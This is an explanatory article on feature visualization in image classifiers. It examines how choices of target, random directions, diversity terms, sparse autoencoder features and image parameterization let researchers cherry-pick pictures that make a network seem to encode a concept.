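# Cherry-picking in feature visualization: how the choice of target, parameterization and image shapes what a network seems to encode

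## How feature visualization works and where choices enter

Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, is a method for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher picks part of a trained network, uses optimization to build an image that strongly activates it, and interprets the image as showing what that part encodes. For example, an image full of fur and snouts suggests that the part detects dogs. Most work on the method concerns networks that classify photographs.

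A feature visualization depends on the network, the quantity the researcher chose to maximize, how the software represents the image while changing it, and which of many finished images the researcher publishes. Someone who tries enough combinations may find an image that seems to show a concept the network hardly uses. People call this cherry-picking, and the strongest version of the worry is that a patient researcher could make a model appear to encode nearly anything.

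### Units, activations and gradients

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, with three values for each pixel: red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, therefore has 150,528 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in many networks replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that image. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

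Many image networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The neurons that share one set of weights form a channel, and their activations make a map of where in the image the channel's pattern occurs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't trust your eyes*, a study of how reliable feature visualizations are, that researchers use "unit" for either a single channel or a single neuron. The last layer usually has one neuron per class, whose activation is the class score, or logit, before the network converts the scores to probabilities.

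Slightly increasing one pixel value can raise a given unit's activation, lower it or leave it unchanged. The gradient lists how sensitive the activation is to each of the 150,528 numbers in the image. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the activation fastest.

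### One run, from noise to picture

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, use the "bell pepper" unit in the last layer of a classifier as an example. The software begins with an image of random noise. It feeds the noise through the network and reads off the unit's activation, computes the gradient, and adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image. Then it feeds the altered image through and does the same again:

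$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the activation and $\epsilon$ is the step size, which people set by trial and error. This is training turned around. Training changes the weights and leaves the images alone, while this loop changes the image and leaves the weights alone. It stops when the activation passes some threshold or after a preset number of steps, and the researcher saves the picture. What the loop is trying to find is

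$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

the image $x$ for which the activation is as high as possible.

On its own, this loop produces an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper but a person sees only as fine-grained coloured noise. So researchers add a regularizer, a term $R(x)$ that penalizes some images more than others, and maximize $a(x) - R(x)$ instead. $R$ might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that smooth images score higher. Another kind of regularizer disturbs the image during optimization. In *Feature Visualization*, the article that set the standard recipe, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again at each of 2,560 steps. Patterns that work only at one exact alignment of pixels then have little chance to build up.

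### Why there can be many answers

Finding the image that most activates a unit is easy in the first layer. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) point out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that a first-layer unit, before any threshold is applied, is a linear function of the image. If the overall strength of the image is fixed, the image that activates the unit most is the unit's own weights, drawn as a picture and scaled to that strength, so every optimization run reaches the same image.

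This stops being true in higher layers, as a toy example shows. Suppose a second-layer unit adds the outputs of two first-layer units, one for vertical stripes and one for horizontal stripes. Each first-layer unit outputs zero until the image matches its pattern by more than 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and then outputs the excess. Pure vertical stripes and pure horizontal stripes each give the second-layer unit an activation of 0.2. An equal blend of the two at the same overall strength matches each pattern at only about 0.71, so it gives zero. The activation therefore has two peaks with a flat stretch between them. An optimization run that starts close to vertical stripes ends at vertical stripes, and the resulting picture doesn't show that horizontal stripes would have activated the unit equally.

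This problem is non-convex, meaning that following the slope uphill leads to the top of a nearby hill, which may not be the highest or the only one. A deep network stacks thousands of such thresholds. In practice, the starting point matters more in some cases than in others. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit on networks trained with handwritten digits and with 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs, and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the runs no longer converged to a single optimum. Nguyen and colleagues report that different starts often converge to similar results, but in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) warn that results depend heavily on the initial image. The effect of the initial image probably depends largely on the network and on what counts as similar.

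### A short history

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues brought the search for a "preferred stimulus" to artificial networks, using gradient ascent to generate it. The method reached a wide public through a Google blog post, *Inceptionism*, by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They generated images of bananas from noise. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to, so that clouds turned into birds and other animals, a variant that became known as DeepDream. The 2017 article by Olah and colleagues then assembled the recipe described above and applied it to every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

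People still use feature visualization, on newer models and for more practical ends. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) runs nearly the same loop on three convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that classifies tissue from cancer patients. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies it to a model that predicts activity in regions of the human brain.

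### Seven decisions

At seven points in this procedure a person has to settle something that the network does not settle.

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which number should rise: one neuron, a channel, a class score, a weighted mix of units | Olah and colleagues mostly used channels; Gustav and colleagues used class scores |
| Parameterization | Which numbers the optimizer adjusts | Erhan and colleagues adjusted pixels; Zhu and Cangelosi adjusted Fourier coefficients, the strengths and positions of waves that add up to the image |
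| Regularizer | What to penalize or disturb, and how strongly | Olah and colleagues shifted, rescaled and rotated the image |
| Seed | How many random starts, and which | Nine per unit for Erhan and colleagues; five per brain region for Bladon and Bent |
| Stopping step | When to take the image | 1,000 steps for Zhu and Cangelosi; 2,560 for Olah and colleagues; 8,192 for Gustav and colleagues |
| Image shown | Which finished image stands for the unit | Erhan and colleagues kept the one with the highest activation |
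| Caption | What to call the pattern, and what to disclose about its selection | Bladon and Bent disclose that they replaced one panel with a clearer face |

A methods section normally gives the target and the number of steps. It is harder to see how the researchers chose them, but often they did so by looking at the pictures. Olah and colleagues prefer class scores to class probabilities because, in their experience, the scores give better-looking images. Gustav and colleagues maximized raw class scores because these gave the most coherent and recognizable images. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping pixel values within the normal range for their digit images, got worse results and dropped the constraint.

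Tuning the recipe to make images readable is reasonable, since an unreadable image is useless. But if people tuned it until the images looked like recognizable things, that resemblance is weak evidence that the units encode those things. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of regularizers in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. A hand-designed regularizer builds in assumptions about what an image should look like, which may not match real photographs, and the mismatch can leave artifacts in the picture.

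### When selection becomes cherry-picking

Two versions of the target, three regularizer strengths, five seeds and four stopping steps combine into 120 settings, and so 120 images of a single unit. A layer of 512 channels would yield 61,440 images, which is too many to print. Some selection is therefore unavoidable, and it isn't dishonest in itself. It becomes cherry-picking when someone shows an image because it suits a story, and either they stated no selection rule or the rule they stated would have picked a different image.

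Keeping the run with the highest activation out of nine is a rule in this sense, because anyone with the network can repeat it and it ignores whether the image looks like anything. Olah and colleagues instead select by appearance when they show images for random directions (arbitrary weighted mixes of units). Their caption says that they hand-picked the directions "for interpretability", so a reader knows not to take the examples as typical. Nguyen and colleagues fall in between. They compare seven versions of the method on a handful of classes, and state that they did not cherry-pick the classes but took those for which earlier papers had published images. Under this rule they did not choose the classes by appearance themselves, but it does not remove any selection the earlier papers made.

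This can happen without bad intent. A researcher might adjust the settings until a unit's image looks like a dog, stop there because the method finally seems to be working, and honestly report the final settings as the method. Suppose that an image has a 2 percent chance of resembling the expected concept by accident. If all 120 settings were independent, the chance of at least one such accident would be 91 percent. The true figure would be lower because images of the same unit tend to share a lot, but it would still be well above 2 percent. A reader who sees one image cannot tell how many came before it.

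No one knows how often this happens. Mucsányi and colleagues write that many units show no pattern a person can interpret and that in many cases "people cherry-pick to generate these images", but they give no count. Cherry-picking is also a problem outside feature visualization. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender who says he prefers explanations that change the fewest facts about an applicant. He tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with more income and two more years of work. This is true, but he withholds the shorter explanation that his own rule selects, which is that being male would have been enough.

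### Why a misleading picture matters

People use these images to find faults in models. Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized images for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had failed to separate the object from the person lifting it, and guessed that training may never have included a dumbbell without an arm. If they had instead published a run in which the arm happened to be missing, readers would have been reassured about the model.

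Nguyen and colleagues went further with a model that captions photographs. They optimized images to produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches with no birds. Then they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch and ran the captioner again, and the caption still mentioned a bird. The edited photograph was evidence for what the optimized images had led them to suspect, that the captioner could mention a bird when none was there, so it hardly matters here how anyone selected the optimized images.

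Often there is no such second test, and the reader has only the picture, which even experts struggle to interpret. Gustav and colleagues asked four pathologists to sort images into nine tissue classes and used Fleiss' kappa to measure their agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The score was 0.75 on real tissue scans and 0.31 on the optimized images. Some classes, such as fat tissue, remained easy to recognize, but the pathologists often disagreed about others, so a caption could easily determine what a reader sees in those images. The researchers advise against treating the images as faithful reconstructions of how the model decides.

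An auditor is in a worse position than any of these researchers. As Geirhos and colleagues note, others have proposed feature visualization as a tool for auditing models, and the company under audit may have something to hide. If the company also makes the images, the auditor sees only the one it submitted, not the other 119.

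## Choosing the target

The count of 120 images for a single unit included only two versions of the target. The number of possible targets is unlimited, because a target can be any quantity the network computes, and the image changes with the target. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues list the first five kinds of target below and also optimize images for directions.

| Target | Quantity the optimizer raises | Usual effect on the picture |
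|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position | The pattern appears in one place |
| Channel | The same channel's activations, added up or averaged over all positions | The pattern repeats across the image |
| Whole layer | The squares of all activations in the layer, added up | Whatever the starting image already suggests grows stronger |
| Class score | The output for one class, before conversion to a probability | Parts of the class's objects, often in several copies |
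| Class probability | The same output after conversion | Harder to recognize, unless a strong prior guides the image |
| Direction | A weighted sum of several units | A blend, or the pattern of whichever unit is easiest to drive |

Some of these effects follow from the arithmetic. A channel's total grows each time the pattern appears somewhere new, so the optimizer fills the image with copies. In the whole-layer target, the slope of $a^2$ is $2a$, so the optimizer pushes large activations harder than small ones. DeepDream turned clouds into birds this way. The clouds weakly activated some bird-like channels, and the optimizer amplified those activations. It would have amplified different ones in another photograph.

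Targeting a channel still requires choosing how to combine its values across positions. Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out that averaging them can cancel what the channel detects. Take a channel that finds vertical edges by subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Along a row, these differences sum to the last pixel minus the first, so the optimizer can raise the average only by changing the borders of the image. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging prevents this. Reinbold and Westermann instead take the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood before averaging. Targeting one central neuron also avoids the cancelling, but the picture then depends on how much of the image affects that neuron.

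### Why a class probability can rise without the class

A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}},$$

where the sum runs over all classes. Only the differences between scores matter. Suppose that a classifier has three classes, all with a score of 5, so that each has a probability of 33 percent. Raising the first score to 7 brings its probability to 79 percent. Leaving it at 5 and lowering the other two to 3 has exactly the same effect. The first score can even fall, to 4, and if the other two drop to 1 its probability still climbs to 91 percent. An optimizer that maximizes the probability may therefore spend its effort on removing evidence for other classes, which needn't make the image look any more like the class in question.

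*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) maximizes the class score $S_c$ rather than the softmax probability $P_c$, because the probability can also be raised by lowering the scores of other classes. Simonyan and colleagues also tried the probability and found the results "not visually prominent". Olah and colleagues had the same experience but are less sure of the cause, since softmax may simply be harder to optimize through. This is plausible, because the slope of $P_c$ with respect to $S_c$ is $P_c(1-P_c)$, which is only about 0.001 when a thousand classes are equally likely, as they might roughly be for an image of noise. But Olah and colleagues also tried a logarithmic form of the objective, which ought to be easier to optimize, and saw no improvement. That counts somewhat against the optimization explanation, though nobody seems to have settled the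 matter. They add that probabilities become usable as targets with a strong learned prior, a generative model that keeps the image close to natural images.

Optimizing a class's score, before softmax, is a way to look for what resembles the class, while optimizing its probability, after softmax, is a way to look for what makes the network prefer that class to others. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes maps of which pixels in a photograph count for or against a class. For a photograph of an elephant, the three leading classes were all kinds of elephant. Their maps look much alike before softmax and rather different after it. This makes sense, because a trunk raises all the elephant scores together and barely changes which is highest.

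The score has the opposite weakness because it ignores the other classes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, optimized images for the "grocery store" score and found that the network's top labels for two of them were "custard apple" and "fig". Captioning either image "what the network thinks is a grocery store" would misstate the network's top prediction.

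### Directions

The activations of a layer's $n$ channels at one position form a list of $n$ numbers, which is also a point in an $n$-dimensional space with one axis per channel. A direction is an arrow $v$ of length 1 in that space, and the corresponding target is

$$v \cdot a = v_1a_1 + v_2a_2 + \dots + v_na_n.$$

If $v$ has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, the target is a single channel. Any direction between two channels' axes can also be a target. Olah and colleagues visualized the sum of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit and got a black-and-white mosaic.

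A layer with 256 channels has 256 axes but unlimited directions. A researcher searching for a picture among those directions has more targets than anyone could try, and many of them differ substantially from each other. The chance that two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a cosine of at least $t$ (where 1 means that they coincide and 0 that they are at right angles) is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$, by a standard bound. For $n = 256$ and $t = 0.5$, an angle of 60 degrees, that is about $10^{-14}$. Among a million random directions, which make about 500 billion pairs, the chance that any two lie within 60 degrees of each other is below 1 percent.

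Directions are still worth looking at because networks may represent features (properties of the input) as directions, a view set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer holds more features than it has neurons, so they can't each have their own neuron, and their directions must overlap and interfere. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that a neuron's threshold can filter out small interference. It also reports that scaling up a layer's activations without changing their direction can change their meaning to later layers. This complicates feature visualization, which drives activations as high as it can.

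Choosing a direction still doesn't determine the objective. Suppose that $v$ weights two channels equally, that one image activates them at 10 and 0, and that another activates both at 4. The first image scores 7.1 on $v \cdot a$ and the second 5.7, so maximizing $v \cdot a$ favors the first image even though it activates only one of the two channels. Reinbold and Westermann use a family of objectives that multiply $v \cdot a$ by a power of the cosine between $v$ and $a$. With the cosine squared, their usual setting, the scores become 3.5 and 5.7, so the second image scores higher. A picture captioned "direction $v$" could therefore show one pattern or two, depending on the power of the cosine used.

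The activations of a finished image don't reveal its target, because an image made for one combination of channels usually activates many others too. Reinbold and Westermann use gradients to recover the target instead. When the optimization succeeds, no small change to the image raises the target's activation any further, so they look for the direction whose gradient at that image is closest to zero. In principle, an auditor with access to the network could use this method to check what an image was made for. They left open whether it works for images that were not made by such an optimization.

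### Are random directions as readable as units?

The unlimited supply of directions matters because even arbitrary ones can seem meaningful. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded that they are just as meaningful as single units. Using real images rather than optimized ones, they took a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found the test images that most activated a unit. They then did the same for random directions. The images in each set seemed to share a property, such as a round stroke at the top. They repeated this with AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, and again saw no difference between the sets for units and those for random directions.

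This is weak evidence for a strong conclusion. The digit experiment presents four rows of images for units and four for random directions, judged by eye, with no ratings and no count of how many rows failed to show a common feature. Common features are also easy to find in digits. One random direction's row is a line of 2s captioned "Direction sensitive to lower left loop", but a row of 2s will share many strokes whatever the direction is.

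Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted instead. They assembled a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. People had supplied the labels, except for the colours, which software added automatically. For each channel they found the activation level that only 0.5 percent of positions exceed, and marked the areas of each image above that level. Then they compared the marked areas with the areas labelled as, say, "lamp", using the ratio

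$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}.$$

A channel with a ratio above 0.04 counted as a detector of its best-matching concept. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8 percent of their area. However, the researchers report that the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds.

They applied this to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes. Then they rotated the space at random, replacing the 256 axes with 256 new ones, still at right angles to each other, and counted again. The rotated axes matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations lowered the count by less. Rotation loses no information, because rotating back recovers the original activations exactly. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network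 Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets and saw a drop in both. When they retrained the layers above a rotated layer, the network reached 51.7 percent accuracy, against 51.9 percent without rotation. So the original axes seem special to a human reader, even though the network performs almost as well without them.

The 80 percent figure counts distinct concepts, so it does not mean that four out of five random directions are unreadable. A direction that encodes something missing from the list of concepts isn't counted. The figure also comes from AlexNet. The researchers found far fewer detectors in a version trained with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, and they suspect that batch normalization acts like a random rotation. The gap between units and random directions may be smaller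 in networks trained this way.

In the longer version, the top images for a rotated axis looked highly consistent for some concepts, such as heads, but the axis matched the concept less well over the whole dataset. This helps explain how the two groups could disagree, because someone who looks at a short row of top images, as Szegedy and colleagues did, would call that axis a head detector.

Neither group tested optimized images. The evidence on those comes mainly from the experience of Olah and colleagues, who say that random directions often seem interpretable, "but at a lower rate than basis directions" (single units). They give no figure, and they hand-picked the examples they display. Their impression agrees with Bau and colleagues about the rate, but it also means that readable pictures of random directions are easy to find.

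If random directions can also give readable pictures, a readable picture is weaker evidence that its target encodes a concept. Suppose, for illustration, that directions which encode a concept give readable pictures 80 percent of the time and random directions 40 percent of the time. A readable picture then doubles the odds that the target encodes a concept, but if those odds were very low to begin with, they are still low. Even if only 5 percent of random directions gave readable pictures, someone who tried 100 would get about five, enough to fill a figure. Each picture would really activate its direction in that network, but it wouldn't show that the direction encodes a concept. Pictures of random directions are therefore a useful control.

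### Several meanings in one unit

Many units have more than one facet, meaning that several different kinds of input activate them, so choosing a single unit doesn't determine what the picture will show. Simonyan and colleagues noticed that a single image for a class could contain different aspects of its appearance. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune argue that this happens because nothing specifies which facet the optimizer should draw, so one corner of the image may become a red pepper and another a green one.

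Their solution is to start each run from an average of similar real images. For a class, they take about 1,300 training images and record the 4,096 activations each one produces in a late layer of the network. They compress these to 50 numbers and then to two, which places similar images close together on a map, and divide the map into ten clusters. They then average the 15 images nearest to each cluster's centre and start a run from the blurry result. For "grocery store", this produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. The same procedure works on units inside the network, using the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activate the unit most. It revealed several facets in units at every level, with more in the higher layers.

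But Nguyen and colleagues chose the number ten themselves. The clustering step returns ten groups whether the unit has three facets or thirty. They also chose to average 15 images because that worked best among the numbers they tried. The ten panels therefore show that the unit responds to a variety of things, but reveal less about how many.

Olah and colleagues optimize several images for the same target at once and add a diversity term that rewards differences between the images.

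1. For each image, take one layer's activations and compute a table $G$, called the Gram matrix. The entry for channels $i$ and $j$ multiplies their activations at every position and adds up the products: $G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i}\,a_{x,y,j}$. It is large if the two channels are active in the same places.
2. Write the table for image $p$ out as one long list of numbers, $g_p$, and compute the cosine between the lists of every two images. A cosine of 1 means that the images combine the channels in the same proportions.
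3. Add up the cosines and put a minus sign in front:

$$C = -\sum_{p \neq q} \cos(g_p, g_q)$$

The optimizer then maximizes the ordinary target together with $C$. Because $G$ sums over positions, moving an object across the image does not increase $C$. To increase it, the images have to differ in texture or in which patterns occur together.

A toy layer with two positions and two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, shows the effect. Image A has fur at both positions and an eye at one, so its table reads (2, 1, 1, 1). Image B has only fur, so its table reads (2, 0, 0, 0). The cosine between them is 0.76. Two copies of A would have a cosine of 1, even if the eye were at a different position in each, so dropping the eye from one of them improves the pair's score by lowering the cosine. If the target unit responds only to fur, this doesn't reduce its activation.

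The ordinary visualization of one unit in the middle of GoogLeNet shows two eyes and downward curves, so the unit looks like a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples (real images that strongly activate the unit) were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

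The toy layer also shows where the method goes wrong. Two copies of B also have a cosine of 1, so the pair gains just as much by adding an eye that has no effect on the unit. Olah and colleagues report that unrelated artifacts, such as eyes, can appear, and that the images may differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, they got several types of ball, but the images didn't cleanly separate footballs from golf balls. The researcher also chooses how strongly to weight the diversity term and how many images to make. The dog-fur conclusion is fairly convincing because it was checked against real images.

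For another unit, optimizing for diverse images produced cats, foxes and car bodies. No single caption fits all of these, and showing only a cat would make the unit look like a "cat unit", even though the image is genuine. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right things to visualize, but admitted they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions instead.

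### Sparse autoencoder features

Much of the work on vision models in 2025 and 2026 gets its directions from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, and each $f_i(a)$ measures how strongly $d_i$ is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. Each pair of $f_i$ and $d_i$ is called a feature, and a researcher can maximize $f_i$ in the same way as a unit's activation.

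*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) did this on GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, with the 2017 recipe. One GoogLeNet unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a leftover double-curve feature. When Gorton trained two more autoencoders with stronger pressure towards sparsity, the leftover feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. Other features responded to curves at angles that no single unit covers. Gorton checked these with synthetic curves of known angle and radius, which is firmer evidence than how a picture looks. The paper presents the results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

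Broader evidence indicates that the features are easier to interpret than neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers rated 640 randomly drawn visualizations of features and neurons per layer, without knowing which was which. They and 16 non-experts found the features more interpretable in every layer. The random selection addresses the concern that someone picked the best examples, but the visualizations were real images with the most active patch marked, so the result is not direct evidence about optimized images.

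The autoencoder limits cherry-picking mainly by producing a finite list of targets before anyone has seen a picture. But the list is long, and it depends on how many features the researcher allows, how sparse they must be, and the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and found that just 30 percent of the features in a language model's dictionary of 131,000 were shared. On vision models, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, matched the features of two runs as closely as possible and got an average cosine of about 0.5 for one common design. In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run. They proposed to stabilize the dictionary by building its directions from averages of real activations. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects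 that their runs all began from the same dictionary, so the agreement between them shows little.

The instability may be less damaging than it sounds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders of 16,384 features on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features mattered much less to the model's predictions. Together they occupied a region of the space that was similar from run to run, but the axes within it differed. Still, at that rate a new seed produces about 4,000 features that a given earlier run lacks, so anyone who wants more targets can train again. Within the unstable region, the choice of axes is about as arbitrary as it was for random directions.

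Readability doesn't validate these features either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on language models but forced the $d_i$ to stay close to random starting directions. A second language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. Its predictions were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for normally trained autoencoders. The result resembles that of Szegedy and colleagues, except that the autoencoder could still learn when each feature should be active, and feature visualization maximizes that activation. When the researchers instead froze the part that determines activation at random values, only about 30 percent of features scored above 70 percent, where guessing gives 50. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, they compared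 dataset examples from trained and random autoencoders by eye and found the difference "not always sharp". They present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

Even with a better target, regularizers can still leave artifacts in the generated picture. An alternative is to collect real images that activate the feature above some threshold. But Zhou and colleagues argue in their 2026 work on features of the vision model DINOv3 that many of these images only just pass, so a slightly different threshold can change which images are included and seem to change what the feature means.

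## Choosing the parameterization and the prior

Once the target is chosen, the optimizer needs a set of numbers to adjust. The simplest choice is the pixels themselves, but without a regularizer they produce the coloured noise described earlier. *Feature Visualization* shows that carefully tuning the step size doesn't prevent this. A long run also brings out some of what the unit detects, but the noise dominates. Any remedy requires an assumption about what natural images look like, usually called a prior. Two priors can give very different pictures of the same unit.

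### Why unconstrained pixels give noise

An optimizer can raise a unit's activation a lot by changing every pixel slightly. Suppose that moving a pixel value by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 changes the activation by only 0.001. If the optimizer moves all 150,528 values in an image by one step, each in the direction that helps, the activation rises by about 150, assuming the effects add up. A person wouldn't notice the change to the image. Nothing makes neighbouring pixels move together, so speckle builds up over many steps.

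Adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them, rely on the same arithmetic. Szegedy and colleagues described them in the 2013 paper that also tested random directions. An attacker starts from a photograph and stops as soon as the network misclassifies it, whereas feature visualization starts from noise and continues for hundreds or thousands of steps. Both follow the network's true gradient, so the resulting noise reflects a real property of the network, but it doesn't show what the unit detects in photographs.

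The architecture also adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, because many convolutional layers skip positions to save computation. If a layer's window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, it covers pixels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6 and so on. Pixels 2 and 4 fall into two windows, but pixels 1, 3 and 5 fall into only one, so the gradient tends to be larger at every second pixel in each direction. *Feature Visualization* says these layers are an important part of the explanation for the noise, but that nobody fully understands why it forms.

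### Penalties and random transformations

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness and colour. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail and sharp edges. The most direct remedy for the noise is to penalize high frequencies, which can be done by penalizing total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress edges and textures such as fur and woven cloth. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel only with neighbours of similar value, preserves edges somewhat better.

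A penalty of this kind is a prior in an exact sense, as Zhou and colleagues point out. If $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularizer $R$, the image that maximizes $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

$$e^{a(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}.$$

The second factor doesn't involve the network at all. Someone who doubles $\lambda$ changes the picture without learning anything new about the unit.

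Among the random transformations, shifts suppress fine patterns especially strongly. Stripes one pixel wide become their own negative when the image moves by one pixel, so over many shifts their effects on the activation tend to cancel. A 16-pixel shift moves a wave as long as a 224-pixel image by at most a fourteenth of its length, so the wave keeps nearly all of its effect.

The 2017 recipe combines its random shifts, rescaling and rotation with a different parameterization. The optimizer adjusts the Fourier coefficients of these waves rather than the pixels. Each of the 2,560 steps converts the current coefficients into an image, pads its edges by 16 pixels, applies the transformations and crops off the padding. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each coefficient, then updates the coefficients at a learning rate of 0.05. None of these numbers is derived from the network under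 study, and they don't work as well for other networks. Deeper networks generally need more and larger transformations.

### How the parameterization changes the picture

Switching from pixels to Fourier coefficients may look like a mere change of notation, since every image can be written either way. It matters because of how gradient steps work. Let $z$ be the numbers that the optimizer adjusts, and let a fixed matrix $A$ turn them into an image, $x = Az$. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives $A^\top g$ as the gradient with respect to $z$. A step of size $\epsilon$ changes $z$ by $\epsilon A^\top g$, and therefore changes the image by

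$$\Delta x = \epsilon\, A A^\top g.$$

With pixels, $A$ is the identity matrix and the image moves along $g$. The image also moves along $g$ with a Fourier transform that leaves all frequencies at their ordinary scale, because $AA^\top$ is then the identity. For plain gradient ascent, the difference comes from how strongly $A$ scales each frequency.

If an image has only two waves, a slow one and a fast one, and $A$ scales them by 1 and 1/10, then a gradient of 1 for both waves in the image moves $z$ by $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon/10$, and the image by $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon/100$. The factor of 1/10 enters twice because changing the second coefficient has little effect on the image, which makes its gradient small, and $A$ then shrinks the resulting step again. Adam largely undoes the first effect by dividing each coefficient's step by the typical size of its gradient. In the actual recipe,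 the ratio of the fast wave's change to the slow wave's would therefore be closer to 1/10 than to 1/100.

The peaks of the activation stay where they were. At a peak $g$ is zero, so the step is zero too, and if $A$ is invertible the step is zero nowhere else. But which peak the optimizer reaches can change. Let $l$ and $h$ be the strengths of the slow and the fast wave, and let the activation be

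$$a(l,h) = \tfrac12(l^2+h^2) - \tfrac14(l^4+h^4) - l^2h^2.$$

For strengths of zero or more, it has two equally high peaks, one with only the slow wave ($l=1$, $h=0$) and one with only the fast wave ($l=0$, $h=1$). Consider two runs that both start at $l=0.1$ and $h=0.2$. If both strengths are updated at the same rate, the fast wave stays stronger and the run ends with the fast wave alone. If the fast wave's strength is updated a hundred times more slowly, the slow wave grows almost to full strength first. By then the gradient for $h$ has turned negative, so the run ends with the slow wave alone. Both runs use the same unit and starting image, but someone who saw only the second picture would caption it "broad, smooth shapes".

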